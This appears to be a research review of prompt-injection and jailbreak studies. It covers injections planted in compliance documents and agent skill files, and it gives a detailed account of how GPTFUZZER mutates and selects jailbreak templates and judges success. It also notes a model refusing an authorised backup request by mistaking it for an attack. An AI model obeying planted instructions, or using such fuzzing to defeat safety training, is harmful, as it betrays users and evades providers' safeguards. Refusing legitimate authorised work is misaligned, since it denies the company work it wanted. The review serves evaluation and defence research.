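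The main question in early 2023 was whether the attack would also work on models trained with human feedback, a method that developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful. According to Vice, the first version of the paper had left this unclear. Bing Chat ran on such a model, so a few successful attacks on it were enough to answer the question. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) recall that their attacks were speculative when the preprint appeared, and that they informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's federal office for information security once "all attacks worked on e.g. Bing as predicted". That claim is too broad, because they had run the worm, the remote control and the poisoned notes only on the mock assistant. They also conclude that there "can be no mitigation", but successful attacks on one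 undefended generation of products cannot establish that.

Later researchers built the controlled comparisons that the 2023 tests lacked. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) contains 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in whether they contain an injection. Other researchers measured the same weakness in material other than web pages.

### Compliance documents

Watson and colleagues tested models that turn six kinds of industrial paperwork into standard forms: product data, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance orders, supplier quotes, quality inspections and customs declarations. A supplier who wants a low bid to look compliant, for example, has a motive to plant instructions in a document that a customer's model will read. The researchers ran five synthetic documents for each task through GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and three small open-weight models.

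Each injection had one of five goals: to override part of the original instructions, leave out required information, insert false information, break the required format, or leak something confidential. It appeared either inside the source document or at the end of the prompt. Watson and colleagues call these passive and active injection, after Greshake and colleagues, but they use "active" differently. In the original scheme, active delivery includes an email that an assistant reads, which is still outside content, whereas text at the end of the prompt is already part of the prompt. The relevant figure for indirect injection is therefore the 57.0% for instructions inside documents, not the higher rate for instructions in the prompt.

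The goal of the attack made more difference than the type of document. Success rates for the six tasks ranged from 59.0% for customs declarations to 70.4% for product data and quality inspections. Overriding instructions worked in 47.7% of trials, while inserting false information worked in at least 74% of trials on every task, and in 97% on maintenance orders. GPT-4o accepted the false information every time. The Claude model, the most resistant overall, accepted it in 45% of trials but never obeyed an override. An override visibly conflicts with the model's instructions, but Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles a genuine user request, since people often tell a model that a figure is out of date.

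The Claude model sometimes reported the attack in the form it was filling in. For one supplier quote, it wrote that the document contained an instruction to change the price to one cent and that it had used the real price. In another case, it wrote that a confidential reference number seemed out of place, but it leaked the number by including it in the warning. However, the researchers' automatic search for signs of a successful attack could also count responses that quoted an injection only to reject it.

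The paper identifies the Claude model as 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another. It also describes three wordings of each injection, which would give 4,500 trials, but it reports 3,000, which matches two wordings. Neither inconsistency affects the main contrast between crude overrides and plausible falsehoods, which is large and appears across all the tasks.

### Agents' skill files

A skill is a folder that teaches an agent a specialised task, such as making presentations. It contains written instructions and sometimes scripts, which are small programs the agent can run. Users often install skills written by strangers. Prompt injection is harder to prevent in a skill than on a web page, where a model could in principle treat all the text as data. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, and the attacker's instruction is mixed in with legitimate ones.

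*SkillSecurer* (2026) describes Skill-Inject (2026) as a controlled benchmark of whether agents obey malicious instructions in skill files while still doing the user's task. It has 202 pairs of an injection and a task. Some injections are blatant, such as an order to delete the user's files. Others are contextual, meaning their harm depends on the setting. For example, an instruction to copy every finished document to a backup server could be company policy or theft. The researchers ran agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in isolated containers, and a judge model checked each agent's answer, files and command log for signs that it had carried out the injection.

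For contextual injections with no extra guidance, the main text gives success rates from 41.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. An appendix table gives 8.6% and 67.6% for the same two models under what appears to be the same condition. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least vulnerable in both sets of figures, but the absolute rates are less reliable than this ranking.

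The benchmark also tested whether stating a policy in the agent's standing instructions would settle the ambiguous cases. According to the appendix, a warning that the action broke the rules cut compliance from 30.2% to 6.5% for GPT-5.2, but only from 67.6% to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A statement that the action was authorised, which should have raised compliance, lowered it from 26.6% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 because the model treated the authorisation as part of the attack. This behaviour is safe in a test, but it would prevent a company from getting backups it really wanted.

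Blatant injections should always fail, but in single attempts their success rates ranged from 35.8% against Haiku 4.5 to 75.3% against GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. In the benchmark's direct comparison, with the instruction written in the skill file, blatant injections succeeded 53.7% of the time and contextual ones 53.8%. Plausibility helped the attacker much less here than in the compliance documents. Hiding the harmful action in a script helped more, raising the rates to 62.8% and 71.8%, respectively, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

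A model can have a low rate without resisting the attacks. GPT-4 had the lowest rate in Skill-Inject, but it completed the fewest tasks, since many skill files were too long for it to read in full. *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, likewise attributes many apparently failed attacks to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file. Haiku 4.5's rate may have been lowered in the same way, as it completed fewer of the users' tasks than any other model in the appendix's table.

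Resistance to injections from one source is also a poor guide to resistance to injections from another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that a model that resisted all 140 handwritten injections in a browser could still fail when the instructions came in a coding skill. The skills were written for the experiment, so the result does not show how many similar ones are in circulation.

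Single attempts also understate what a persistent attacker can do. Skill-Inject varied the skill, the user's task and the position of each blatant injection, and between 72.2% and 97.2% of the injections worked at least once, depending on the model. These figures come from a smaller set of injections and a different judge, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Position accounted for most of the variation. Changing only the user's task made no significant difference, much as Liu and colleagues found for the tasks in their benchmark.

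Stronger attacks have since raised the success rates on Skill-Inject's tasks. *SkillSecurer* reports an 89% success rate for one attack against GPT-5.2 on a subset of 25 tasks. In *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026), another attack succeeded against the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 at rates between 67% and 84%, depending on the harm.

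## How GPTFUZZER generates jailbreak templates

People wrote the early injections and jailbreak templates by hand, and a provider that learns of one can train its next model to refuse it. Yu and colleagues motivate GPTFUZZER by testing how well such an update protects a model. They took a template that had worked on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and tried it on the June version, for which OpenAI had announced better refusals. The June version refused, but after the researchers added text to the beginning of the template, both versions answered the forbidden question.

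This one case proves that a blocked template can work again, but not that most will. The researchers also tested 77 human-written templates on both versions, using each template with 100 forbidden questions. The average number of templates that worked on a question fell from 51.55 to 22.38. Success rates fell by more than 90 percentage points for seven templates and rose for nine, mostly by very little. Yet for every question, at least one template still worked on the June version. OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed in the update, so the researchers could only suppose that it had trained the model on known jailbreaks.

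A tester who relies on handwritten templates has to find new ones after each model update, and may miss weaknesses that nobody has thought to test. Yu and colleagues wanted a program that would make small changes to templates automatically and identify which changes helped.

### The seeds and the reward

GPTFUZZER's 77 seeds come from an earlier research collection of jailbreaks shared online. Each seed is a template with a gap for the question, set within a scenario such as a story or a conversation. The researchers left out templates that a person would have to rewrite for every question, including one that splits the question in two and hides the halves in a word game. They also condensed templates that needed several turns of conversation into a single message. Each attempt at a question therefore takes one query to the target model, which makes the queries in a search easy to count.

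Each round follows the usual fuzzing cycle. A second language model turns the chosen seed into a new template, and GPTFUZZER inserts a question into it and sends the result to the target model. The template joins the pool of seeds only if the judge finds a jailbreak. The rounds continue until GPTFUZZER uses up its query budget or meets another stopping condition.

The judge's verdict also determines a reward, which guides the choice of later seeds. When the program tries a template on one question, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. When it tries a template on many questions at once, the reward is the share that succeed. In *LLM-Fuzzer*, a later version of the same work, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of 18 harmful responses out of 20, which earn a reward of 0.9. Any template with a reward above zero joins the pool, so one that works on only one question in 100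 still becomes a seed.

The reward is of little use when GPTFUZZER attacks a single question, because every reward is zero until the first success, which ends the search. If each question starts with a fresh pool, as the published description implies, the pool also contains only the original seeds during the search, and the only information the search produces is how often each seed has been tried. The selection methods matter when the aim is a template that works on many questions, because the search then continues after its first successes.

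### Choosing which seed to change

The researchers included three standard seed-selection methods for comparison. Random selection gives every seed the same chance. Round-robin selection, which AFL uses, goes through the pool in order, then starts again. Both spread queries widely, but they use as many on a seed that rarely produces a working jailbreak as on one that often does, even though the human-written templates differed greatly in strength.

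The third method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler can exploit the machine that has paid best so far or explore the others, one of which may be better. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) measures a strategy by its regret, the expected loss from not always playing the best machine. It proves that the regret of a simple rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, so the average loss per play shrinks towards zero.

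The rule gives each machine a score made up of its average reward so far and an allowance for uncertainty, and the gambler plays the machine with the highest score. GPTFUZZER treats each seed as a machine and calculates

score = *r̄* + *c* · √(2 ln *N* / (*n* + 1))

Here *r̄* is the seed's average reward, *N* is the number of rounds so far, *n* is the number of times the program has chosen this seed, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. The allowance shrinks as *n* rises because the average becomes more reliable. In the original rule the denominator is *n*, so the gambler must play every machine once before every machine has a score. Adding 1 to the denominator lets GPTFUZZER score a seed it has never chosen.

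Suppose that 100 rounds have passed and *c* is 0.5. One seed has an average reward of 0.6 from 20 selections, and another has an average of 0.3 from only two:

- First seed: 0.6 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 100 / 21) ≈ 0.93
- Second seed: 0.3 + 0.5 · √(2 ln 100 / 3) ≈ 1.18

The program chooses the second seed, even though its average is half as high, because two attempts are too few to judge it by. If its average stays at 0.3 over three more attempts, its score drops to about 0.92 and the first seed is ahead again.

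Auer and colleagues' proof does not apply to fuzzing because it assumes a fixed set of machines whose average payouts stay the same, whereas a fuzzer keeps adding new seeds. The goals also differ, because a gambler wants the largest total payout and loses nothing by playing one good machine forever, but a tester who keeps changing one good template may end up with hundreds of near copies.

Yu and colleagues warn that if an early seed succeeds, UCB may keep favouring it and its descendants and never find better templates elsewhere in the pool. One way this could happen is through the high scores the formula gives new templates. In the example above, a new template with no selections and no reward would score about 1.52, more than either of the older seeds, so the program would try it almost at once. A seed that produces many successful variants would therefore fill the next rounds with its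 own offspring.

### Searching a family tree of templates

GPTFUZZER records which template each new one came from, which helps it spread its search more widely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already done this for ordinary software in *Evolutionary Mutation-based Fuzzing as Monte Carlo Tree Search*. They arranged a fuzzer's seeds in a tree, with each new input attached to the one it was made from. Mutations are usually small, so an input and its offspring tend to run neighbouring parts of the program, and each branch of the tree roughly corresponds to one region of the code. A fuzzer that ignores these relationships can stay in one region for as long as it keeps finding something new there. On one standard set of test programs, the version with the tree found 87 vulnerabilities, slightly more than the 83 found by AFL.

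In GPTFUZZER's tree, the 77 human-written templates sit directly beneath an empty root, and each branch contains related wordings. The program chooses which template to mutate by Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from game-playing programs. It starts at the root and moves to the highest-scoring template on the next level, then to the highest-scoring of that template's children, and so on until it reaches a leaf, a template with no children, which it mutates.

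The score at each step is almost the same as the UCB score, except that *N* now counts visits to the parent rather than total rounds. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced this use of UCB within a tree and called it UCT. The search therefore compares each template only with its siblings, not with the whole pool. At the top level it compares the original seeds, so a family of hundreds of templates still counts as one seed.

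After the judge scores the new template, the program updates the average reward of every template on the path from the root. Suppose an original seed has an average of 0.3 after four visits, and a mutation further down its branch earns 0.6. The seed's average rises to (4 × 0.3 + 0.6) / 5, or 0.36. A failed mutation counts as zero and lowers the averages along its path. The seed's average therefore reflects how well its whole branch has done, and the program uses it to decide whether to return to that branch.

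Yu and colleagues found two faults in this procedure for their purpose, and their modified version, MCTS-Explore, has a remedy for each.

The first fault is that ordinary tree search always ends at a leaf, so once a template has any offspring, the program never mutates it again, however good it was. MCTS-Explore therefore stops early with probability *p* each time it moves down a level, and mutates the template it has reached. Yu and colleagues set *p* to 0.1 in the 2024 paper. If the best path runs through three templates, the program chooses the first 10% of the time, the second 9% of the time and the third 81% of the time.

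Zhao and colleagues had earlier fixed the same problem differently. They gave each internal node (a seed that already had offspring) an extra leaf representing the seed itself, so that the algorithm could compare the seed's past results with those of its offspring. MCTS-Explore's method is simpler but cruder, because it reselects poor parents as often as excellent ones.

The second fault is that the search can still follow one family deeper and deeper. MCTS-Explore reduces the reward for a success according to the length of the path that led to it:

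adjusted reward = max(reward − *α* · path length, *β*)

In the 2024 paper, the penalty *α* is 0.1 and the minimum *β* is 0.2. The path includes the root, so a path of length 3 consists of the root, an original seed and one of its offspring. If a mutation of that offspring earns a reward of 0.9, the adjusted reward is 0.9 − (3 × 0.1) = 0.6. On a path of length 8, the penalty would reduce the same reward to 0.1, so the minimum of 0.2 applies instead. The same success therefore counts for less deep in the tree than near the root, which makes the program more likely to try another family. Because of the minimum, a successful mutation always counts for more than a failure, for which the reward remains zero.

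With these settings, the minimum also hides differences between templates. On a path of length 3, a template that works on 1 question in 100 and one that works on 50 both receive 0.2, so the search treats them the same until it has tried their offspring. This affects only which templates the program selects next, not the success rate that the researchers report for a template. It may not matter much in practice, because results against one target model stayed fairly stable when Yu and colleagues varied *β* between 0 and 0.5 or made moderate changes to *α* and *p*.

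### Changing a template with a language model

GPTFUZZER uses a language model to modify jailbreak templates, because the random changes that software fuzzers make would soon turn them into nonsense. The published experiments used ChatGPT with its temperature set to 1.0, so that it sampled each word from the likely candidates rather than always choosing the most likely one. The same seed and request could therefore produce a different variant every time.

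The program chooses at random among five kinds of change, called mutation operators. The table shows each one applied to this harmless template: "Dear editor, I have read your newspaper every morning for years and I trust your advice. Please tell me [question]."

| Operator | What the mutation model does | Effect on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a new template in a similar style with different content | A regular visitor writes to a museum director |
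| Crossover | Blends two templates into one | The letter merges with a holiday postcard |
| Expand | Adds sentences at the beginning | The reader first describes the breakfast table |
| Shorten | Condenses long sentences | "Dear editor, please tell me [question]." |
| Rephrase | Rewords each sentence but keeps its meaning | The reader makes the same points in other words |

The generate and crossover operators mainly add variety to the pool, while the others modify an existing template. Shorten also helps when a template is too long for the target model's input limit. Expand automates the change from the researchers' first example, in which adding text to the beginning of a blocked template made it work again.

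The expand operator adds text only at the beginning of a template because ChatGPT could not reliably add it anywhere else. The researchers had several models use each operator to make five variants of each of five templates, then scored the results by hand from 0 (irrelevant to the request) to 3 (exactly as requested). ChatGPT averaged 2.73 for shortening, 2.60 for expanding and 1.63 for crossover, but only 0.23 for inserting new sentences inside the template. GPT-4 scored 1.96 on insertion but was only slightly better than ChatGPT on most of the other tasks, and it took 15.3 minutes to complete the whole test, compared with 5.7 for ChatGPT. The researchers chose ChatGPT for its speed and dropped the insertion operator.

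Crossover may still be useful even with a low score, because the scores measure how well the model followed the researchers' instructions. The judge separately determines whether a template works on the target model, and a botched blend of two templates may still work.

The mutation model is also vulnerable to a kind of accidental prompt injection, since a jailbreak template consists largely of commands that the model might follow instead of editing. The researchers told the model not to follow these commands and put markers around the template. Nobody was attacking the mutation model, so following them would only waste a round.

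None of the operators alters the forbidden question, so Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a filter could reject many of the prompts by matching keywords in the question. They also acknowledge that the new templates often share expressions and structure with the human-written ones, and that the program has trouble finding new patterns of attack. GPTFUZZER is therefore better suited to checking whether a fix holds against variants of known jailbreaks than to discovering new kinds.

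### What counts as a jailbreak

The search depends on the judge, so Yu and colleagues first had to define success. For example, a template might tell the model to play a hacker and explain how to make money from hacking, and the judge then has to classify the model's response. Yu and colleagues found no clear definition of success in earlier work and drew up four classes of response while labelling examples by hand.

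- Full refusal: the model declines, perhaps with a reason or a warning.
- Partial refusal: it talks like a hacker but withholds the explanation and recommends legal work instead.
- Partial compliance: it gives the explanation and adds that hacking is illegal.
- Full compliance: it gives the explanation without any warning.

The researchers count partial and full compliance as jailbreaks. The model's tone and any disclaimers make no difference, because a reader can use the forbidden content either way. The content also doesn't have to be correct. Confident instructions that would never work still count as full compliance, so a success rate based on these classes measures how often safety training fails and may overstate how much real help an attacker gets.

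These distinctions are hard for simple programs to make. One common method searches the response for phrases typical of refusals, such as apologies or the word "illegal", and counts the response as a jailbreak if it finds none. It mistakes partial compliance for refusal whenever the model adds a warning. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags toxic content, can miss responses that are harmful only in light of the question. For example, advice to gather a skilled team and plan carefully contains nothing toxic, even when the question was how to rob a bank.

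### Training the judge

Yu and colleagues (2024) trained their own judge from RoBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text and far smaller than GPT-4. They asked ChatGPT 100 questions with each of the 77 templates and labelled the 7,700 responses by hand. They report that this took about three days for four researchers, who discussed unclear responses and voted on their labels.

The researchers used 80% of the responses for training and kept the other 1,540 for testing. No question appeared in both parts, so the judge could not do well by memorizing what harmful answers to particular questions looked like. The table compares the judge with four alternatives on the test responses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that a method labels as jailbreaks.

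| Method | Accuracy | Share of jailbreaks detected | False positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI moderation | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

The rates imply that about 35% of the test responses were jailbreaks. Labelling every response a refusal would therefore have been right about 65% of the time, and the moderation service was hardly more accurate than that. RoBERTa made about 59 mistakes, split almost evenly between missed jailbreaks and false alarms. Its speed mattered nearly as much as its accuracy, because a search may need to classify tens of thousands of responses, and GPT-4 would have been slow and expensive.

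The comparison favours RoBERTa in one respect, because it was trained on more than 6,000 examples labelled by the same people who labelled the test examples, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 were given only written instructions. Yu and colleagues accept that better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

The 96.2% also comes from easier conditions than those of an actual search. The test questions were new to the judge, but the 77 templates were not, and all the responses came from ChatGPT. During a search, the judge has to assess responses to templates created after its training, and those responses often come from another company's model with its own style of refusal. As the researchers describe it, the judge also classifies each response without seeing the question, so it can recognise the style of a forbidden answer but cannot check whether the model answered what the attacker asked. The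 2024 paper reports exactly the same accuracy, apparently from the same test, so its figure is not a second measurement.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the search

A false positive rate of 2.7% is low for a single response, but when a search makes many attempts against a resistant model, false positives can outnumber real jailbreaks. If a target model gives 1,000 responses and only ten are real jailbreaks, a judge with the published error rates would detect about nine of them and wrongly flag about 27 other responses, so three-quarters of the apparent successes would be mistakes.

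GPTFUZZER is more sensitive to such mistakes because it keeps a template after a single apparent success, even when it tries the template on 100 questions. If the judge's errors were independent, a template that failed on all 100 would still have about a 94% chance of entering the pool. The real chance is probably much lower, because errors are likely to cluster in ambiguous responses, and the judge is unlikely to misread a curt refusal, even when the model repeats it 100 times. A template that produces many partial refusals is a greater danger. A few errors could add it to the pool and earn it the minimum reward of 0.2, and templates mutated from it could then produce the same misleading responses.

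Yu and colleagues found some misclassified responses and report that people usually had trouble classifying them too. Misclassification is less of a problem for the top templates than for the pool as a whole, because an error rate near 2.7% could not by itself give a template a 60% success rate. However, a systematic error, in which the judge misclassifies one particular style of response nearly every time, could still produce a high rate.

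Other tests of judges are a reason to treat the 96.2% figure with caution. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) compared six judges with the majority view of human labellers on 100 responses. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model, which may not be GPTFUZZER's, agreed with the majority 80% of the time and had a false positive rate of 22%. The sample is small, but the gap between 22% and 2.7% is too wide to be due to chance if the two judges are similar.

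Newer judges still misclassify some responses. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best judge, JADES, reached 92.3% accuracy on one set of human-labelled responses, with a false positive rate of 5.8%. A second set excluded refusals, leaving mostly ambiguous responses. Most judges still had fairly high accuracy on this set, but a much smaller share of the responses they flagged were real jailbreaks. GPTFUZZER's judge scored 96.2% on an easier test, in which much of the material was refusals.

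## What GPTFUZZER's experiments found

Yu and colleagues published GPTFUZZER's first results in September 2023 and a second set, in *LLM-Fuzzer*, in August 2024. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they attacked, and by the time of *AJF* (2025), a study of a later jailbreaking method, the version of GPT-4 used in earlier comparisons was no longer accessible. The success rates below are therefore weak evidence about current models, but they show whether the search worked and which parts of it mattered.

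### The human-written templates alone

Yu and colleagues first tried each of the 77 human-written templates, without fuzzing, on 100 forbidden questions from two public collections. The questions range in seriousness from how to rob a bank to how to play a crude prank. The target models were ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5), Vicuna-7B (a small open-weight chat model), and Llama-2-7B-Chat (a Meta model of the same size with much more safety training).

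On both ChatGPT and Vicuna, the best single template worked on 99 of the 100 questions, and the best five together worked on all of them. Any high success rate GPTFUZZER later achieved on these two models is therefore weak evidence that its search is effective, because a template someone had posted online already left almost no room for improvement.

Llama-2 was much more resistant, with a top-1 ASR of 20% and a top-5 ASR of 47%. Of the 77 templates, 47 never worked, and only 96 of the 7,700 combinations of template and question succeeded. Every template failed on 46 of the questions, which became the fuzzer's first test.

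### The questions that resisted every template

GPTFUZZER worked on each of the 46 questions separately. It sent Llama-2 up to 500 queries per question and stopped at the first success. Yu and colleagues ran this test with four different sets of seeds. They used the same sets in a second test, in which GPTFUZZER looked for templates that would work on all 100 questions.

| Starting seeds | Resistant questions solved | Average queries | Top-1 ASR, 100 questions | Top-5 ASR, 100 questions |
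|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 of 46 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 of 46 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 of 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Good seeds made the search for a single question much faster. The five best templates had failed on all 46 questions in their original wording, but when GPTFUZZER started from them, it solved every question in about 22 queries on average, often with only a small change to a template.

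The seeds that had never worked still led to success on 21 questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that these templates may have been too weak on their own, or that Meta may have trained Llama-2 to refuse them specifically. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. If the second is correct, the result would show that such training does not extend to close variants, which was the original motivation for GPTFUZZER.

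The comparison with human-written templates is slightly uneven, because those templates had 77 attempts at each question and the fuzzer had up to 500 more. Another 500 attempts of any kind might have led the model to answer some of the questions. This objection is weakest for the best five seeds, which needed fewer queries than the human-written templates had used.

### One template for many questions

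In the second test, GPTFUZZER tried every new template on all 100 questions, so its budget of 50,000 queries covered 500 templates. The best of them worked on 47% to 60% of the questions, depending on the seeds, compared with 20% for the best human-written template. The top-5 ASR rose from 47% to between 87% and 96%.

The choice of seeds mattered much less here. Seeds that had never worked led to a higher top-1 ASR than seeds that had, and using all 77 gave the best top-1 ASR but the worst top-5 ASR. Yu and colleagues think the larger budget gave the search time to recover from a poor start. They ran each version only once, so some of the differences may also be due to chance.

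GPTFUZZER's abstract claims success rates of over 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2 "even with suboptimal initial seed templates". The Llama-2 rate was 93% when up to five templates could be tried on each question, but the best single template worked on only 53% of questions. The claim holds up better for ChatGPT. Only three human-written templates had failed on every question, and GPTFUZZER used them to produce a template that worked on all 100.

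The worst result in this test was on Vicuna, which should have been the easiest target. The top-1 ASR was about 40% and the top-5 ASR was just above 65%. Only one human-written template had failed completely on Vicuna, so the program had a single seed to start from. Evidently the search can use templates that failed, but it needs several of them.

All these rates come from the same 100 questions that the program used to choose the best of 500 templates. Some of the chosen templates probably scored well partly by luck and would do a little worse on new questions.

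### Transfer to new questions and models

The transfer test avoids that problem. GPTFUZZER used 80,000 queries to attack ChatGPT, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B together, and kept a template only if it had worked on at least one question for all three. Yu and colleagues then tried the five best templates with 100 new questions on the original models and nine others.

The top-5 ASR was 100% on ChatGPT, both sizes of Vicuna and Baichuan-13B, an open-weight Chinese model. It was about 80% on the largest version of Llama-2, which has ten times as many parameters as the version used in the search. Among the commercial models that the search had never queried, it was about 95% for Google's PaLM 2, 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2, and just over 60% for both GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The researchers had no API access to Claude 2, PaLM 2 or Bard, so they attacked them through the companies'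 websites. Those results may reflect any filters on the sites as well as the models' own training.

GPTFUZZER did better than every other method in the comparison on every model. On commercial models, the five best human-written templates came second, ahead of GCG, a white-box method that uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that makes it comply. Masterkey, which had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times without checking which versions worked, did about as well as the human-written templates. This is evidence for fuzzing, because Masterkey also used a language model to reword templates but lacked feedback from the target model and GPTFUZZER's range of mutations.

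### The 2024 experiments

For the second paper, Yu and colleagues chose harder questions. They sampled from the same two collections until they had 100 on which all 77 human-written templates failed, both for Llama-2-7B and for the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, so the starting success rate was zero. They ran each experiment five times, and the table gives the averages with standard deviations.

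| Result | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions solved one at a time, of 100 | 96.9 ± 1.9 | 90.0 ± 1.4 |
| Queries per question | 225 ± 39 | 345 ± 46 |
| Cost per successful template | $0.048 | $0.062 |
| Top-1 ASR after 50,000 queries | 89.2% ± 0.7 | 57.8% ± 3.0 |
| Top-5 ASR after 50,000 queries | 93.1% ± 1.5 | 85.0% ± 3.6 |

Yu and colleagues estimated the costs from OpenAI's prices and the number of tokens in a successful search, about 64,000 for GPT-3.5 and 83,000 for Llama-2. The estimates leave out the hardware and the three days that four people spent labelling responses to train the judge. Even so, a few cents per question would not have stopped anyone. The experiments for the first paper, by comparison, used over 300 million ChatGPT tokens in total.

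The Llama-2 success rates for one template on many questions are almost the same as in 2023, when all 77 seeds gave 60% and 87%. Yet the human-written templates had already worked on more than half the questions in 2023 and on none in 2024. A question's resistance to the original templates therefore seems to have been a poor predictor of its resistance to their variants.

The paper reports that an average of 96.85 GPT-3.5 questions were solved over five runs on 100 questions, but the average of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2. Three of the four success rates in the table fail the same check in their unrounded form. Yu and colleagues may have averaged in some way they did not describe. It would take a far larger error to change the main result, but the decimal places are not very reliable.

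The 2024 transfer test again rewarded a template only if it worked on all three models in the search, but raised the budget from 80,000 to 150,000 queries. The top-5 ASR exceeded 80% on seven of the 12 new models, including Claude 1.2, PaLM 2 and the two larger versions of Llama-2. The best single template's ASR exceeded 40% on eight.

Google's Gemini 1.0 was the clear exception, with the lowest success rates. Yu and colleagues suggest that Google had tested it extensively against attacks of this kind. Filtering is another possible explanation. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for automated jailbreaking, notes that Google's programming interface for Gemini Pro applied filters that outside testers could not switch off. When an attack failed, a tester couldn't tell whether the model had refused or a filter had blocked it. The templates' weak transfer may therefore reflect Google's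 complete system more than how it trained the model. Anthropic's interface for Claude also applied such filters, though the templates did well on at least one Claude model.

### Which parts of the search mattered

Both papers include ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. In 2023, Yu and colleagues limited GPTFUZZER to one mutation operator at a time. In 2024, they instead removed one operator and kept the other four. The table shows the 2024 results for Llama-2.

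| Version | Top-1 ASR | Top-5 ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.8% | 85.0% |
| Random seed selection | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin selection | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| Ordinary tree search | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| UCB | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Without generate | 54.4% | 82.3% |
| Without crossover | 52.4% | 79.2% |
| Without expand | 51.4% | 80.0% |
| Without shorten | 55.3% | 83.0% |
| Without rephrase | 55.6% | 83.8% |

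Seed selection affected top-1 ASR more than any single operator did. Choosing seeds at random lowered it by about 24 percentage points and taking them in turn lowered it by about 29, whereas removing an operator lowered it by between two and six. The 2023 results for random, round-robin and UCB selection were all within three points of these.

The important difference is between methods that use past results and methods that ignore them. UCB, the simple rule from the gambling problem, came within four points of MCTS-Explore, the researchers' own method. Repeated runs of the complete system varied by about three points, so a four-point gap between averages of five runs is suggestive but not decisive. Ordinary tree search did worse than UCB, so arranging the templates in a family tree didn't help until Yu and colleagues added their two modifications.

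GPTFUZZER modified ordinary tree search to create MCTS-Explore, which was meant to keep the search from concentrating on a few families of templates. The paper's diagrams show that UCB and ordinary tree search built on a small number of seeds, while MCTS-Explore spread its attempts more evenly. But the diagrams trace the templates' ancestry and don't measure how different the templates are. UCB's narrow search also did nearly as well on the reported measures, so the value of the extra variety remains mostly an assumption.

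The operators can evidently substitute for one another, so losing any one matters little as long as several remain. Removing the rephrase or shorten operator lowered the ASR by only two or three points, which could be chance. Using only one operator, as in the 2023 test, reduced the top-1 ASR from 60% to between 23% (shorten) and 47% (crossover). Crossover and expand were the most useful operators in both years. Because expand always lengthens a template, Yu and colleagues wondered whether longer templates were more effective, but they did not test this.

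### Could the judge's mistakes explain the results?

If the judge's false positives were random, even the published rate of 2.7% would let most useless templates into the pool. The experiment on the 46 resistant questions can test this. If the judge had made random errors at that rate on Llama-2's refusals, a search would have reported a false success after about 37 queries on average, and would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 500 queries without one. But with the seeds that had never worked, 25 of the 46 questions went through all 500 queries without an apparent success. Even if the successes on the other 21 questions had all been mistakes, the judge's false positive rate would have been only about 0.1%.

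Random errors therefore can't explain the Llama-2 results. The published rate came from ChatGPT's responses to human-written templates. Many of those responses were ambiguous, while Llama-2's refusals were probably clearer. Systematic errors, in which the judge regularly misreads one style of response, are harder to rule out.

Such errors are more serious because the same judge guided the search and scored the results. A search that keeps whatever the judge approves will also find templates that score well only because the judge is wrong. *HarmBench* criticises other automated attacks for the same practice and provides two classifiers, one for the search and one for the final score. Testing GPTFUZZER's templates on new questions and new models does not solve this problem, because Yu and colleagues used the same judge there too.

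*HarmBench* also includes an independent test of GPTFUZZER's judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 75% of responses, far below the 96% in Yu and colleagues' own test. GPT-4 agreed on 88%, and *HarmBench*'s own classifier on 93%. Part of the drop comes from a different definition of success. Under *HarmBench*'s rules, a response doesn't count as a success if it is vague or very short, or if it is harmful but doesn't do what the request asked.

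Three further tests in *HarmBench* show what kind of mistakes the judge made:

- It was right about 96% of ordinary, harmless responses.
- It was right about 69% of responses that began with a refusal and then gave the harmful content anyway.
- It was right about only 35% of responses that were harmful but answered a different request.

The last figure is unsurprising, because the judge never sees the question. Such responses inflate a success rate, while missed jailbreaks like those in the second test lower it, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the published rates. Yu and colleagues acknowledge on the project's code page that the judge works poorly on some questions and in other languages. They also admit that some of their hand-made labels may be wrong, partly because reading so much toxic material was stressful.

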